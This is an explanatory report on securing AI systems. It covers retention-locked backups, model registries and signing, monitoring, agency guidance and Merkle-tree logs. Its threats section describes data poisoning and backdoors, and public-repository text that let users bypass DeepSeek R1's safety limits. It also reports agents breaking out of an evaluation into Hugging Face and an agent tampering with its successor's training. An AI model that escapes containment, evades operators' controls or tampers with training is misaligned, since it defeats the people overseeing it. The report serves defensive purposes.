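# Security by design for AI systems: immutable storage, model governance and real-time monitoring

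## The parts of the architecture and the threats it faces

An artificial intelligence system depends on ordinary computing infrastructure, including disks that hold its training data, machines that train and run the model, accounts that control access, and logs. Attackers can target any of these, as they can with other software, but they can also attack the model itself, which learns its behaviour from data rather than following written instructions that a reviewer can read. Security by design means planning protection for all of these parts before building the system. The architecture has three main parts: storage whose contents nobody can alter for a set time, strict rules about which models and data may enter use, and continuous monitoring.

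### One company's model, from records to logs

A company that wants an AI assistant for its staff might download an openly available language model, fine-tune it (train it further) on its own records, and run the result on its own machines. The European standards body ETSI describes similar cases. ETSI (2025) has a mid-size software company that trains an open-access model on additional data to detect fraudulent payments, and *A world first* (ETSI, 2026) mentions a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential casework. Under ETSI's security standard for AI, EN 304 223 of December 2025, a business that both adapts and deploys a model is a "developer" and a "system operator". The company therefore has the duties of both roles, and it cannot leave the security of its fine-tuned model to whoever made the original.

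The work starts with two inputs, the original model and the company's records. The model arrives from a public repository as a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The records, such as contracts, customer emails and support tickets, come from the company's business systems, and staff copy a selection into a training set. The company has to keep the records confidential, and also accurate, because the model will learn from whatever they contain. Provenance, the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it, is also worth protecting and easy to overlook. For public training data, ETSI recommends noting at least the source and the date and time of collection. A developer who later hears of a poisoned website can then check whether its pages are in the training set.

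Next, the training machines adjust the weights, saving snapshots called checkpoints as they go and then a finished weight file. The new weights are themselves an asset to protect, since they carry traces of private records. The training code and settings also need protection, because a small change to them can alter the model just as a change in the data can. ETSI requires a separate environment for training and does not allow non-public training data outside it.

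The finished file goes to the model registry, the catalogue from which the company releases approved versions into use. Someone tests the candidate, someone approves it, and the registry stores it with its version number. The company must protect the approval as well as the file, because anyone who can change the entry that marks version 7 as approved can give the staff a different model.

A serving machine then fetches the approved version and answers questions. The answers also depend on a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. Editing a few lines of this prompt can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the weights, which is a good reason to keep the log of prompt changes that ETSI recommends. If the assistant can search documents or send mail, its permissions also need guarding.

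Every step produces logs that record who opened which file, which model version answered which question, and what failed. Staff will paste confidential material into their questions, so the logs need to be kept as secret as the records. The logs may also be the only evidence of an intrusion, so an intruder has a reason to delete them.

### Security by design, cyber resilience and zero trust

Security by design means making protection a requirement from the first design decision instead of adding it to a finished system. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, applies the idea to products that reasonably protect against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies argue that manufacturers cannot add this protection later. On its web page about the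 principle, CISA describes the aim as significantly reducing exploitable flaws before a product reaches the market. The agencies acknowledge that such products will still have vulnerabilities.

Cyber resilience deals with the flaws that remain. It is the ability to keep working during an attack and to recover to a trustworthy state afterwards. The US standards agency NIST also includes anticipating an attack and adapting after it in its glossary entry *cyber resiliency*. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, assume that the attacker will get through the defences and stay for a long time. They compare a resilient system to the human body, which fights off most illnesses, repairs itself after others, and does not always return to its earlier health. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats*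 (2021), Ron Ross compared it to a house where burglars who come through the front door find a vault or a safe in every room.

For the company, security by design might mean deciding, before the first training run, that serving machines may read from the registry but never write to it. Cyber resilience would be the ability to put last month's model back into service the morning after a break-in and to show that it is the same model. The two overlap, since Ross and colleagues also want resilience built into the architecture from the start. This matters in practice because a protected copy made after someone has tampered with the data preserves the tampering.

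Zero trust means checking every request for access and assuming that a breach may already have happened. Under an older approach, a request from inside the office network counted as safe. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* moves protection from network segments to individual resources, because remote staff, personal devices and cloud services have made network location a poor guide to safety. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* add that tight limits on access should contain the damage from a breach automatically. So when a training job requests permission to write a new version to the company's registry, the registry checks the job's identity and its need for that permission, even if the request comes from a server in the next rack.

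### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, including a weight file of many gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same 64 characters, while changing a single weight gives an unrelated result. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than fingerprints, but the method relies on nobody being able to find them in practice. If the hashes match, the company can conclude that the file is identical to the one it fingerprinted earlier. The check gives no protection against an intruder who can replace the stored fingerprint along with the file.

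A digital signature ties a file's hash to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Model signing applies this procedure to models. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact weights, but not that the model behaves well. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures for other models.

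### What each part is for

For recovery, the company keeps copies of its training set, approved models and logs in immutable storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set time has passed. In its strict form, this retention lock binds administrators too. If staff approve a bad model, the previous version is still available. If an intruder evades the monitoring and wipes the disks, the copies survive. But the lock does not stop anyone from reading a file, and it preserves corrupted data as well as clean data. It can also conflict with ETSI's requirement that operators delete data securely at the end of a system's life, since the company cannot delete a locked copy early.

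Model governance is the set of rules and technical checks that determine which models and data may enter use, who may introduce them, and what approval they need. Its purpose is to stop a wrong model before it runs. It includes the registry, model signing and the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the data, code and models that went into a system. Governance also makes up for a weakness of storage. If someone alters a weight file on an ordinary, unlocked disk, the signature check at loading time fails and the serving machine refuses the file. Governance helps monitoring too, since a team that knows which version should be running can recognise one that should not. It fails when the approver is deceived or is an impostor.

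Real-time monitoring means collecting and examining logs as events happen, to shorten dwell time, the time between an intrusion or corruption and its discovery. It can catch activity that the rules allow, such as a valid account suddenly copying every checkpoint at three in the morning. Immutable storage also depends on monitoring, because the locks expire. If a company makes a copy every day, locks each one for 30 days, and discovers poisoned records 20 days after they arrived, some of the locked copies are still clean. If discovery takes 45 days, every locked copy contains the poisoned records, and the clean copies have been open to deletion for at least two weeks.

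Monitoring will sometimes miss an attack. Ross and colleagues point out that many of their resilience techniques, including redundancy and dividing a system into segments in advance, do not assume that an attack has been detected. Only two, analytic monitoring and contextual awareness, directly involve detecting an attack or its effects. Storage and governance therefore have to be useful even when monitoring detects nothing.

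Under the principle CISA calls defence in depth, the compromise of one security control should not compromise the whole system. Having three parts does not guarantee this. If one administrator account can shorten the retention lock, approve models and switch off the alerts, that account is a single point of failure for all three.

### The threats, matched to the example

Deleting or encrypting data is the most ordinary attack. An intruder wipes the company's files, or encrypts them and demands money for the key (ransomware). Any stored data can be a target, including the collected records, the checkpoints, the registry and the logs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, present a threat model for tampering with the most advanced AI systems. They mention ransomware only to explain why criminals will seldom attempt such tampering, since conventional crime pays better for less technical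 effort. By the same reasoning, a company of ordinary size should probably worry about ransomware first.

The registry, the training machines and the serving machines all hold weights that someone might steal. Because the original model is public, a thief gains only what fine-tuning added, but the fine-tuning used confidential records. Other attacks are slower and don't require access to the weights file. ETSI (2025) defines model extraction as an attack in which someone sends the model queries and builds an approximation of it from the answers. In model inversion, the attacker uses the answers to infer sensitive facts in the training data. Immutable storage doesn't prevent any of these attacks, so the defence has to come from access rules and monitoring.

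Data poisoning is the planting of training data that makes the resulting model misbehave. One way it can reach the company is through the original model, whose makers probably trained it on text from the public web. The company usually cannot inspect that text. Banerjee and Aarne report a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They also describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that became training material for DeepSeek R1, which enabled users to bypass the model's safety limits.

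The other path for poisoned data is the company's own records. Banerjee and Aarne reason that poisoning private fine-tuning data mostly takes an insider. That is less reassuring here because the training set includes customer emails, which outsiders wrote. Filtering may not catch the poison either. In one experiment they cite, a language model used as a judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. ETSI expects poisoning to be discovered after training, if at all.

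An attacker can train a malicious version of a model elsewhere and substitute it for the good one, either in the registry or on the way from there to the serving machine. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits to the weights, such as setting many to zero or adding random noise, fairly easy to detect, because the developer can compare the result with saved checkpoints and their recorded performance. A careful replacement may perform normally, so they recommend checksums (hashes used to detect changes), signed checkpoints and a provenance check at each stage of development. A model can also be malicious when it is first downloaded, and NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) warns that model files may carry harmful code. Signature checks will not catch this if the publisher is dishonest, because the signature will be valid.

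The access an attacker gains from stolen credentials depends on whose they are. An office worker's login gives access to the assistant, a training engineer's to the records and checkpoints, and a registry administrator's to the approval process. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with an imagined attack of this sort, set in 2028, in which intelligence officers trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their logins, study its data filters, and flood public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass those filters. Employees can abuse their own access without stealing credentials, and Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely.

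The last threat is an intruder that is itself an AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it run commands and pursue a task over many steps. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile treats blocking AI-enabled attacks and securing AI systems as separate focus areas. One of Banerjee and Aarne's four main types of attacker is an agent with unintended goals, for instance one that tampers with the training of its successor. They judged that current models probably could not do this. They made that judgement before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models of the kind the example company downloaded. Such an agent could enter the example company's systems by any of the routes above. It could also be the company's own assistant, if staff have given it permission to run commands.

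ETSI tells developers and operators to expect a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems even after they have applied controls.

### Kinds of evidence

Expert guidance shows what experienced defenders recommend and sometimes why, but it does not measure how well those recommendations work. Agreement between documents is weaker evidence when one body based its text on another's, as ETSI did with earlier British guidance.

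A proof gives certainty about a design, under stated assumptions. For example, it can establish that nobody can alter an old log entry unnoticed if the hash function is secure and the auditor has an authentic copy of the latest fingerprint. It cannot establish whether the company's auditor has such a copy.

Controlled tests compare outcomes with and without a defence, so they can show that the defence caused the difference. Their results apply to the attacks tested, and real attackers may use others. Assessors who attack a whole working system can find gaps between parts that each pass their own test, such as the shared administrator account. If they find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have lacked time or skill.

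Surveys and field measurements can show how common a practice or a type of attack is, but they are poor at showing cause, because companies that pay for locked backups probably differ from others in many ways and respondents may not know about the intrusions they missed. Incident reports prove that a particular failure can happen outside a laboratory, and a good one traces how it happened step by step. They don't provide a failure rate, because attacks that a defence stopped seldom lead to a report.

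## Expert judgement: what official guidance and standards require

Government agencies recommended something close to the three-part architecture in April 2024, when the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is voluntary guidance for organisations, mainly high-value targets, that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It therefore covers the example company's downloaded model well but its fine-tuning only in part.

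### What the agencies asked for in 2024

The agencies cover immutable storage in one bullet point, under disaster recovery. They advise operators to use an immutable backup system, "depending on the requirements of the system", so that nobody can change any stored object, especially log data. They do not specify how long objects should stay locked or whether an administrator should be able to unlock them. Those two choices largely determine how well the lock protects the data from an intruder who has an administrator's password.

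NSA and its partners ask operators to hash each model release, archive an encrypted copy in a tamper-proof location, and store the hashes or encryption keys in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a device that makes keys hard to extract. An intruder who breaks into the archive will therefore not find the hashes or keys there.

The archive makes rollback possible. The agencies want organisations to be able to return quickly to the last known good state if an update causes problems or someone compromises the system, with a person in the loop as a failsafe. Recovering from a compromise is harder because someone first has to work out when the tampering began, whereas after a faulty update the last good version is usually the previous one. The agencies also ask organisations to irretrievably delete components such as training models and keys once the process that exposes them has ended.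 Like ETSI's deletion rule, this conflicts with keeping locked copies.

The strictest governance advice from NSA and its partners is to limit access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can reach them alone, and to isolate the weights in a vault or a separate restricted zone. If the example company did this, a thief with one engineer's password could not copy or replace the assistant's weights. Staff should inspect a model from outside in a secure development zone before it enters the main network, and scan it for malicious code where suitable scanners exist. They should also run a full evaluation before deploying any new version. To protect against poisoning, the agencies suggest a catalogue of trusted data sources. They also tell operators to require a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how, from the system's main developer,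 though a company that downloads an open model for free has little power to require one.

For monitoring, the agencies ask operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set up automatic alerts. Operators should watch for unauthorised changes to the model's architecture and settings, and for very frequent or repetitive queries, which can be a sign of an automated attack. They should also be able to block a suspicious user at once or, in a major incident, cut every incoming connection to the model. The agencies advise operators to weigh the risks of automating this work with other AI tools, and to keep a person involved where needed.

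### Later guidance

Since then the agencies have mostly added guidance on specific subjects. They issued guidance on AI data in 2025, and NSA later released an information sheet on the AI supply chain. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the sheet divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. NSA advises organisations to run integrity checks, maintain verified model registries, identify their suppliers and subcontractors, and ask for AI and software bills of materials. The advice on suppliers is more concrete than in 2024, when the agencies told operators to evaluate their suppliers but did not mention bills of materials.

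Unlike the 2024 guidance, which is for operators, ETSI's EN 304 223 also sets requirements for developers, so it covers the example company's fine-tuning.

The newest joint guidance deals with AI agents that, without instruction, get around an operator's controls during training or evaluation. NIST, NSA and CISA issued it in October 2026 as ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One recommended step is to confirm that the agents are contained before they resume work.

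### NIST's two unfinished projects

NIST is working on two larger documents. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For securing AI systems, it rates logging 1 and backups 2.

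Their advice on backups is more specific than the 2024 advice. They recommend protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files. They note that AI adds new things to log, such as detection thresholds and the settings in force when the model produced an answer. They also advise operators to track AI traffic separately from other network traffic, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system caused an event.

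Megas and colleagues also qualify the idea of rolling back. They write that recovery from the simplest incidents means restoring data, updating software or changing credentials, while harder ones may require a return to an older version, and the hardest may require complete retraining. Going back to an earlier model does not help if it has the same flaw, such as a weakness to a certain kind of hostile input, and building a new model without the flaw may be difficult. For the example company, a locked copy of last month's model is a good remedy if someone replaced the weights last week, but it would not remove a backdoor that came with the original download.

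The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026 and three online sessions in the spring. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the stability of the profile over time and the need for a consistent vocabulary among the workshop's themes. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft.

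The priorities may be dropped altogether, as NIST preferred in the *Discussion Essay* (2026) it circulated before the first spring session. NIST argued that hospitals, shops and power companies need different orderings, and that AI changes so fast that a ranking would soon make the document outdated. Both reasons are sensible, but a document without priorities would be less useful to a small company deciding whether to pay for better logging or better backups first.

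The second project is more detailed and adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls (individual safeguards such as access limits or integrity checks), to AI through overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adjusted for a particular technology. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST does not require anyone to use them, and describes them as a starting point.

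Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In an annotated outline of January 2026, NIST (2026) moved the target to the quarter ending in June and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In late October 2026 the outline was still the latest draft on the project page (NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*). The outline covers predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The overlay that would fit the example company's assistant comes later in the series. NIST also assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" baseline of controls, which many companies of ordinary size probably do not.

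The new name on both project pages comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 20 October NIST accordingly renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, as COSIS, but left its earlier documents unchanged. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* explains that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. Readers searching for the overlays will therefore find two names for the same project, and neither indicates how capable the systems are.

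### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but Articles 9 to 15, which include its duties on logging and cybersecurity, apply mainly to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for biometric identification, education, migration and recruitment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents these articles as a sequence of safeguards. Article 12 requires record-keeping, which in practice means that the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attacks on training data and pre-trained components as well as ordinary intrusions. Neither article prescribes immutable storage or a tamper-evident log.

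The Act originally scheduled the high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so providers should check the current timetable before relying on the original date.

An assistant that answers staff questions about contracts would probably not be high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the personnel department began using it to filter job applications. The company would then be responsible for compliance even though it did not make the underlying model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's development and compliance teams, consider this the hard case because the system's provider needs technical information from the model's maker to show that the system complies, and may not get it. They add that even open models remain hard to interpret.

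### Does AI need controls of its own?

The experts who write and comment on this guidance disagree about how much of it should be specific to AI. In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever they found nothing special about AI, and many comments were about that phrase.

NIST holds that AI needs few new controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, told a public webinar that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". For their example of model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model, they listed eleven possible defences, all from the existing SP 800-53 catalogue, including least privilege, change control, integrity checks, monitoring, input validation and supply chain controls. To replace the example company's weights,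 an attacker needs write access to a file, and decades of practice have gone into preventing that. NIST also says that encrypting model weights to keep them secret is no different from encrypting any other data in cold storage.

In its January outline, NIST also filled in eleven sample controls for predictive AI and marked no change to the requirement itself in any of them. It added explanations to all eleven and, for vulnerability scanning, suggested when to scan. Many organisations already use these controls and have methods for assessing them, so a separate set of rules for AI could duplicate or contradict what they do. NIST reports that people consulted on the profile have consistently felt strongly that it should build on what exists.

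Even an organisation that met NIST's starting assumption would have to add some of these "existing" controls, because six of the eleven sample controls are outside the moderate baseline.

Some commenters on the draft argued that language models have features that standard controls do not fully cover: their behaviour is dynamic, outsiders can extract their weights, hostile prompts can manipulate them, and their training data can carry its own risks. Others warned that the stock phrase can hide where AI does change the risk. They proposed agreeing on minimum standards for matters such as provenance checkpoints, agents' privileges, and the tests a restored system must pass before it returns to use.

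Megas and colleagues themselves give some of the best examples for this side. They compare two services that look up information in a database. One sends exact queries in a conventional database language, so the operator can tightly control what it fetches and shares. The other uses AI to search by meaning, which makes it harder to control what it reveals. Both have access control, but in the second it cannot separate what may be shared from what may not as precisely. They also describe AI behaviour in general as more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and AI faults as harder to diagnose.

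After a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, NIST concluded that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response, and is considering a second part on harm from misuse or malfunction with no attacker involved. It may also update its guidance on logs to cover events in a model's life, provenance and forensic evidence. These revisions look substantial, but they are consistent with the view that AI needs few new controls, since NIST is revising its existing guides rather than replacing them.

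Part of the disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that an organisation should validate inputs and test its backups, and NIST can fairly call these existing controls. The more important question is whether a control still works when it protects a model. Controls that depend on whether a file has changed or who may open it seem to, since a retention lock, a hash or a two-person rule works the same way on a weight file as on a payroll file. The critics have the better argument about controls that depend on telling good content from bad. Validating a form field can mean checking that a date field contains a date, but a poisoned customer email is still a valid email, and filters can miss the poison, as in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Checking that a restored backup is sound raises the same problem, because a matching hash does not rule out a backdoor.

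NIST has shifted its position slightly and now prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which reports the result of a search. However, its preferred definition of that phrase still adds that an organisation's existing programme is sufficient for AI systems. NIST listed but did not choose an alternative definition that would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components and to the channels through which AI produces output and takes action. That reminder would have been useful to the example company, which gives its assistant permission to search documents and perhaps to send mail.

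### The evidence behind the recommendations

Little of this guidance rests on published tests of the measures it recommends. The April 2024 document cites 19 works, 11 of them from government agencies. For immutable backups, NSA and its partners cite earlier guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, whose cybersecurity centre co-wrote the 2024 document. For archived copies of models, they cite guidance led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also co-wrote it. For two-person control over weights, the only reference is a CISA goal about separating ordinary accounts from privileged ones. The list does include one academic paper, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, on whether red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults) is a silver bullet or "security theater".

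The Cyber AI Profile cites far more research, especially on attacks, but its advice on backups has a similar basis. For that advice, Megas and colleagues refer readers to NIST's own catalogue, a security framework from the software company Databricks, and ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks and defences that the non-profit MITRE maintains. In many other places, mostly in the column on AI-enabled attacks, they note that AI-specific references are still pending.

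The recommendations still deserve some weight. NSA and its partners investigate intrusions that never become public, so their emphasis on logs may reflect cases they cannot describe, though outsiders cannot check this. NIST's drafts drew more than a thousand comments, so someone has probably pointed out any obvious omission. But commenters are self-selected, and they can only report what they think will work. The guidance contains no estimate of how many attacks locked backups, two-person control or thorough logs would stop, or at what cost.

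The agencies advise organisations to hire outside experts to audit and attack an AI system before deployment. This could produce better evidence, but the agencies do not ask anyone to publish the results.

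## Proofs: what immutable storage and tamper-evident logs guarantee

People use the word "immutable" for both retention locks, which prevent changes, and tamper-evident logs, which only let an auditor discover changes afterwards. The example company could use a tamper-evident log to show that nobody has rewritten the history of who approved each model.

Cryptographers can also prove what a tamper-evident log guarantees under stated assumptions, whereas a customer relying on a storage lock has the supplier's account of how the storage behaves, and perhaps an outside assessment. Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a log with provable guarantees in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their accompanying slides contrast it with "write only" appliances, whose security depends on the appliance working correctly.

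### Retention locks

Amazon S3, for example, stores files in online containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a lock works only in a bucket that keeps every version of a file, and it protects one version at a time. If someone uploads a new file under the same name, S3 stores it beside the locked one. If someone deletes the file by name, the request succeeds and S3 adds a "delete marker", which makes the file appear deleted although the locked version remains. S3 blocks only requests to delete the locked version itself.

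An intruder therefore cannot destroy the locked weights of version 7, but can upload other weights under the same name. A serving machine that requests the file by name will then receive the intruder's weights. To avoid this, the company has to request the exact version by its identifier or check the file's hash when loading it.

Each retention lock has an end date and one of two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete the file or shorten the lock if the request includes an instruction to bypass it. The S3 web console adds that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete the file there, and so can an intruder who has stolen that administrator's password. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file, shorten the lock or change the mode, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The only way to delete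 the file before the lock ends is to delete the whole AWS account.

The 2024 joint guidance left this choice to operators. Compliance mode is clearly stronger against a stolen password, but anyone who can close the account can still destroy the backups in it. The company would do better to keep them in an account separate from everything else, with a root login that nobody uses from day to day.

Mistakes in compliance mode can also be expensive. If someone types 2036 instead of 2027, the company pays for the storage until 2036, so AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first. Any user who can set a retention period can also lengthen one, and an intruder with that permission could lock worthless files for years at the company's expense. A bucket policy can prevent this by setting a maximum period. It can also set a minimum. Otherwise, because the period on an individual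 file overrides the bucket's default, a misconfigured backup script could write copies with one-day locks.

AWS reports that Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under US financial record-keeping rules. Apart from that assessment, customers rely on Amazon's own software and staff. A company that runs its own locked storage relies on its own staff instead, and software locks on ordinary disks will not stop someone who can remove the disks.

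### Hash chains

The tamper-evident log grew out of work on dating digital documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked how an inventor could show that a digital document existed on a certain day, when anyone can alter a file without leaving marks. The numbered, sewn-in pages of a paper laboratory notebook make tampering visible. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same property for data, even if the service that issued the dates was dishonest.

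A timestamping service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it would then see all its clients' secrets and need a great deal of storage, and it might lose or corrupt its copies. A client can avoid these problems by sending only a hash of the document and receiving a signed certificate that contains the hash and the date. But the service could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

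Haber and Stornetta's solution was to link the certificates, so that each one contains the details of the previous request and a hash of the link before that. To back-date a document to last Tuesday, the service would have to insert the document's hash into the certificates it issued just after that date, which other clients already hold.

Crosby and Wallach write the basic hash chain as Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ), where Xₙ is the nth entry, Cₙ is the log's fingerprint after that entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If an intruder edits entry 40 of the company's 100-entry approval log so that it names a different model, C₄₀ changes. C₄₁ then changes because it is computed from C₄₀, and so on up to C₁₀₀. An auditor who wrote down the old C₁₀₀ will see that the new one does not match.

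Haber and Stornetta conceded one loophole, that a dishonest service could prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an attack in which a single user can back-date a document by colluding with the service, despite the claim that nobody needs to trust the service. A protocol can evidently fail even when its algorithms are secure.

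Chains are also slow to check. To show that one entry belongs to a log, the log's keeper must provide the hash of every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a log of 80 million events, the average is 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

### Merkle trees

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of encryption keys. Hashes are combined in pairs, and the results are paired again, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so the service needs to publish only the root. To prove later that an entry was included, someone needs only the other hash from each pairing between that entry and the root.

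Certificate Transparency uses such trees for public logs of website certificates, the files that vouch for a site's identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Under their rules, an approval log with eight entries would have this tree:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H12345678 |
| Halves | H1234, H5678 |
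| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

H5 and H6 are the hashes of entries 5 and 6. H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together. Likewise, H5678 is the hash of H56 and H78, and the root is the hash of the two halves' hashes. Before hashing, the software puts a byte with the value 0 in front of a single entry and a byte with the value 1 in front of a joined pair. Without these bytes, someone could pass off the joined pair H5 and H6 as a log entry, because its hash would be H56.

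Suppose entry 6 records the approval of version 7, and an auditor who already has the root wants to check that the entry is in the log. The auditor has the entry's text and asks the log's keeper for three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The check has four steps:

1. Hash the text of entry 6 to get H6.
2. Join H5 and H6 and hash them to get H56.
3. Join H56 and H78 and hash them to get H5678.
4. Join H1234 and H5678 and hash them to get the root.

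If the result equals the root the auditor holds, entry 6 is in the log exactly as written. The auditor never sees the other seven entries, which is useful if they are confidential.

If an intruder changes entry 6 and finds three hashes that still lead to the same root, the original and forged calculations start from different texts and end with the same result. At some step, two different inputs must therefore have produced the same hash. Such a pair is infeasible to find for a sound hash function, so forging the entry is at least as hard as breaking the hash function.

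This check does not show whether the log's keeper rewrote anything between two visits. For that, the auditor needs a consistency proof, which compares an old root with a new one. Suppose the auditor noted the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the keeper supplies a single hash, H5678. The auditor hashes H1234 and H5678 together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged, because the new root was computed from the old one.

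The check takes more work if the old log had six entries, because its root was then the hash of H1234 and H56, which appears nowhere in the new tree. The keeper supplies H56, H78 and H1234. The auditor rebuilds the old root from H1234 and H56, which confirms that those two hashes are genuine, and then adds H78 to rebuild the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged and the keeper has only added entries 7 and 8.

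Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is present. Eight entries need 3 hashes because 2³ is 8, and a million need 20 because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas the same proof in a hash chain of a million entries would take about 16 megabytes on average. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of one more hash for consistency proofs, or 21 for a million entries.

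Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on four million log entries from their department's servers, which they replayed 20 times to make 80 million. The prototype could prove that any entry was in the log with about 3 kilobytes of hashes and search labels. On one processor core it added 1,750 entries a second, with most of the time spent on signing, while the servers produced about ten a second. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14.0-gigabyte log, but its size depends on the number of entries and not on their length, so the overhead would be proportionally smaller for an assistant's log of long questions and answers. The extra storage and computing are probably not a good reason for the company to go without a tree.

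### What the proofs assume

According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the security of their scheme depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. A working log also needs secure keys and trustworthy clocks.

The proofs depend on the hash function, and some flaws in it do more damage than others. If people can create pairs of files with the same hash, an insider could prepare two such model files, get colleagues to approve the harmless one, and swap in the other later. But if they still cannot match the hash of an existing file, the insider could not secretly alter an entry that somebody else wrote. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which cryptographers have since produced such pairs.

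Bayer and colleagues' remedy is to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together, using a better method, before the old method breaks. The old certificate keeps its value because the new time-stamp shows that it existed before anyone could forge one. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues added the document because, once people can make two documents with the same hash, a certificate alone no longer shows which document it belongs to. For the same reason, the company would have to rehash its logged records, not just the old root.

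Companies are most likely to neglect the need for an outside keeper of the latest fingerprint. If it is on the same server as the log, an intruder can change entry 40, recalculate everything after it and replace the fingerprint, and the forged log will pass every check. An intruder can also delete the last few entries and present an older, genuine fingerprint. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and prints its current fingerprint in the *New York Times*, which few intruders could alter in every copy. The example company could send its fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, though an intruder could still rewrite anything logged since the last one was sent.

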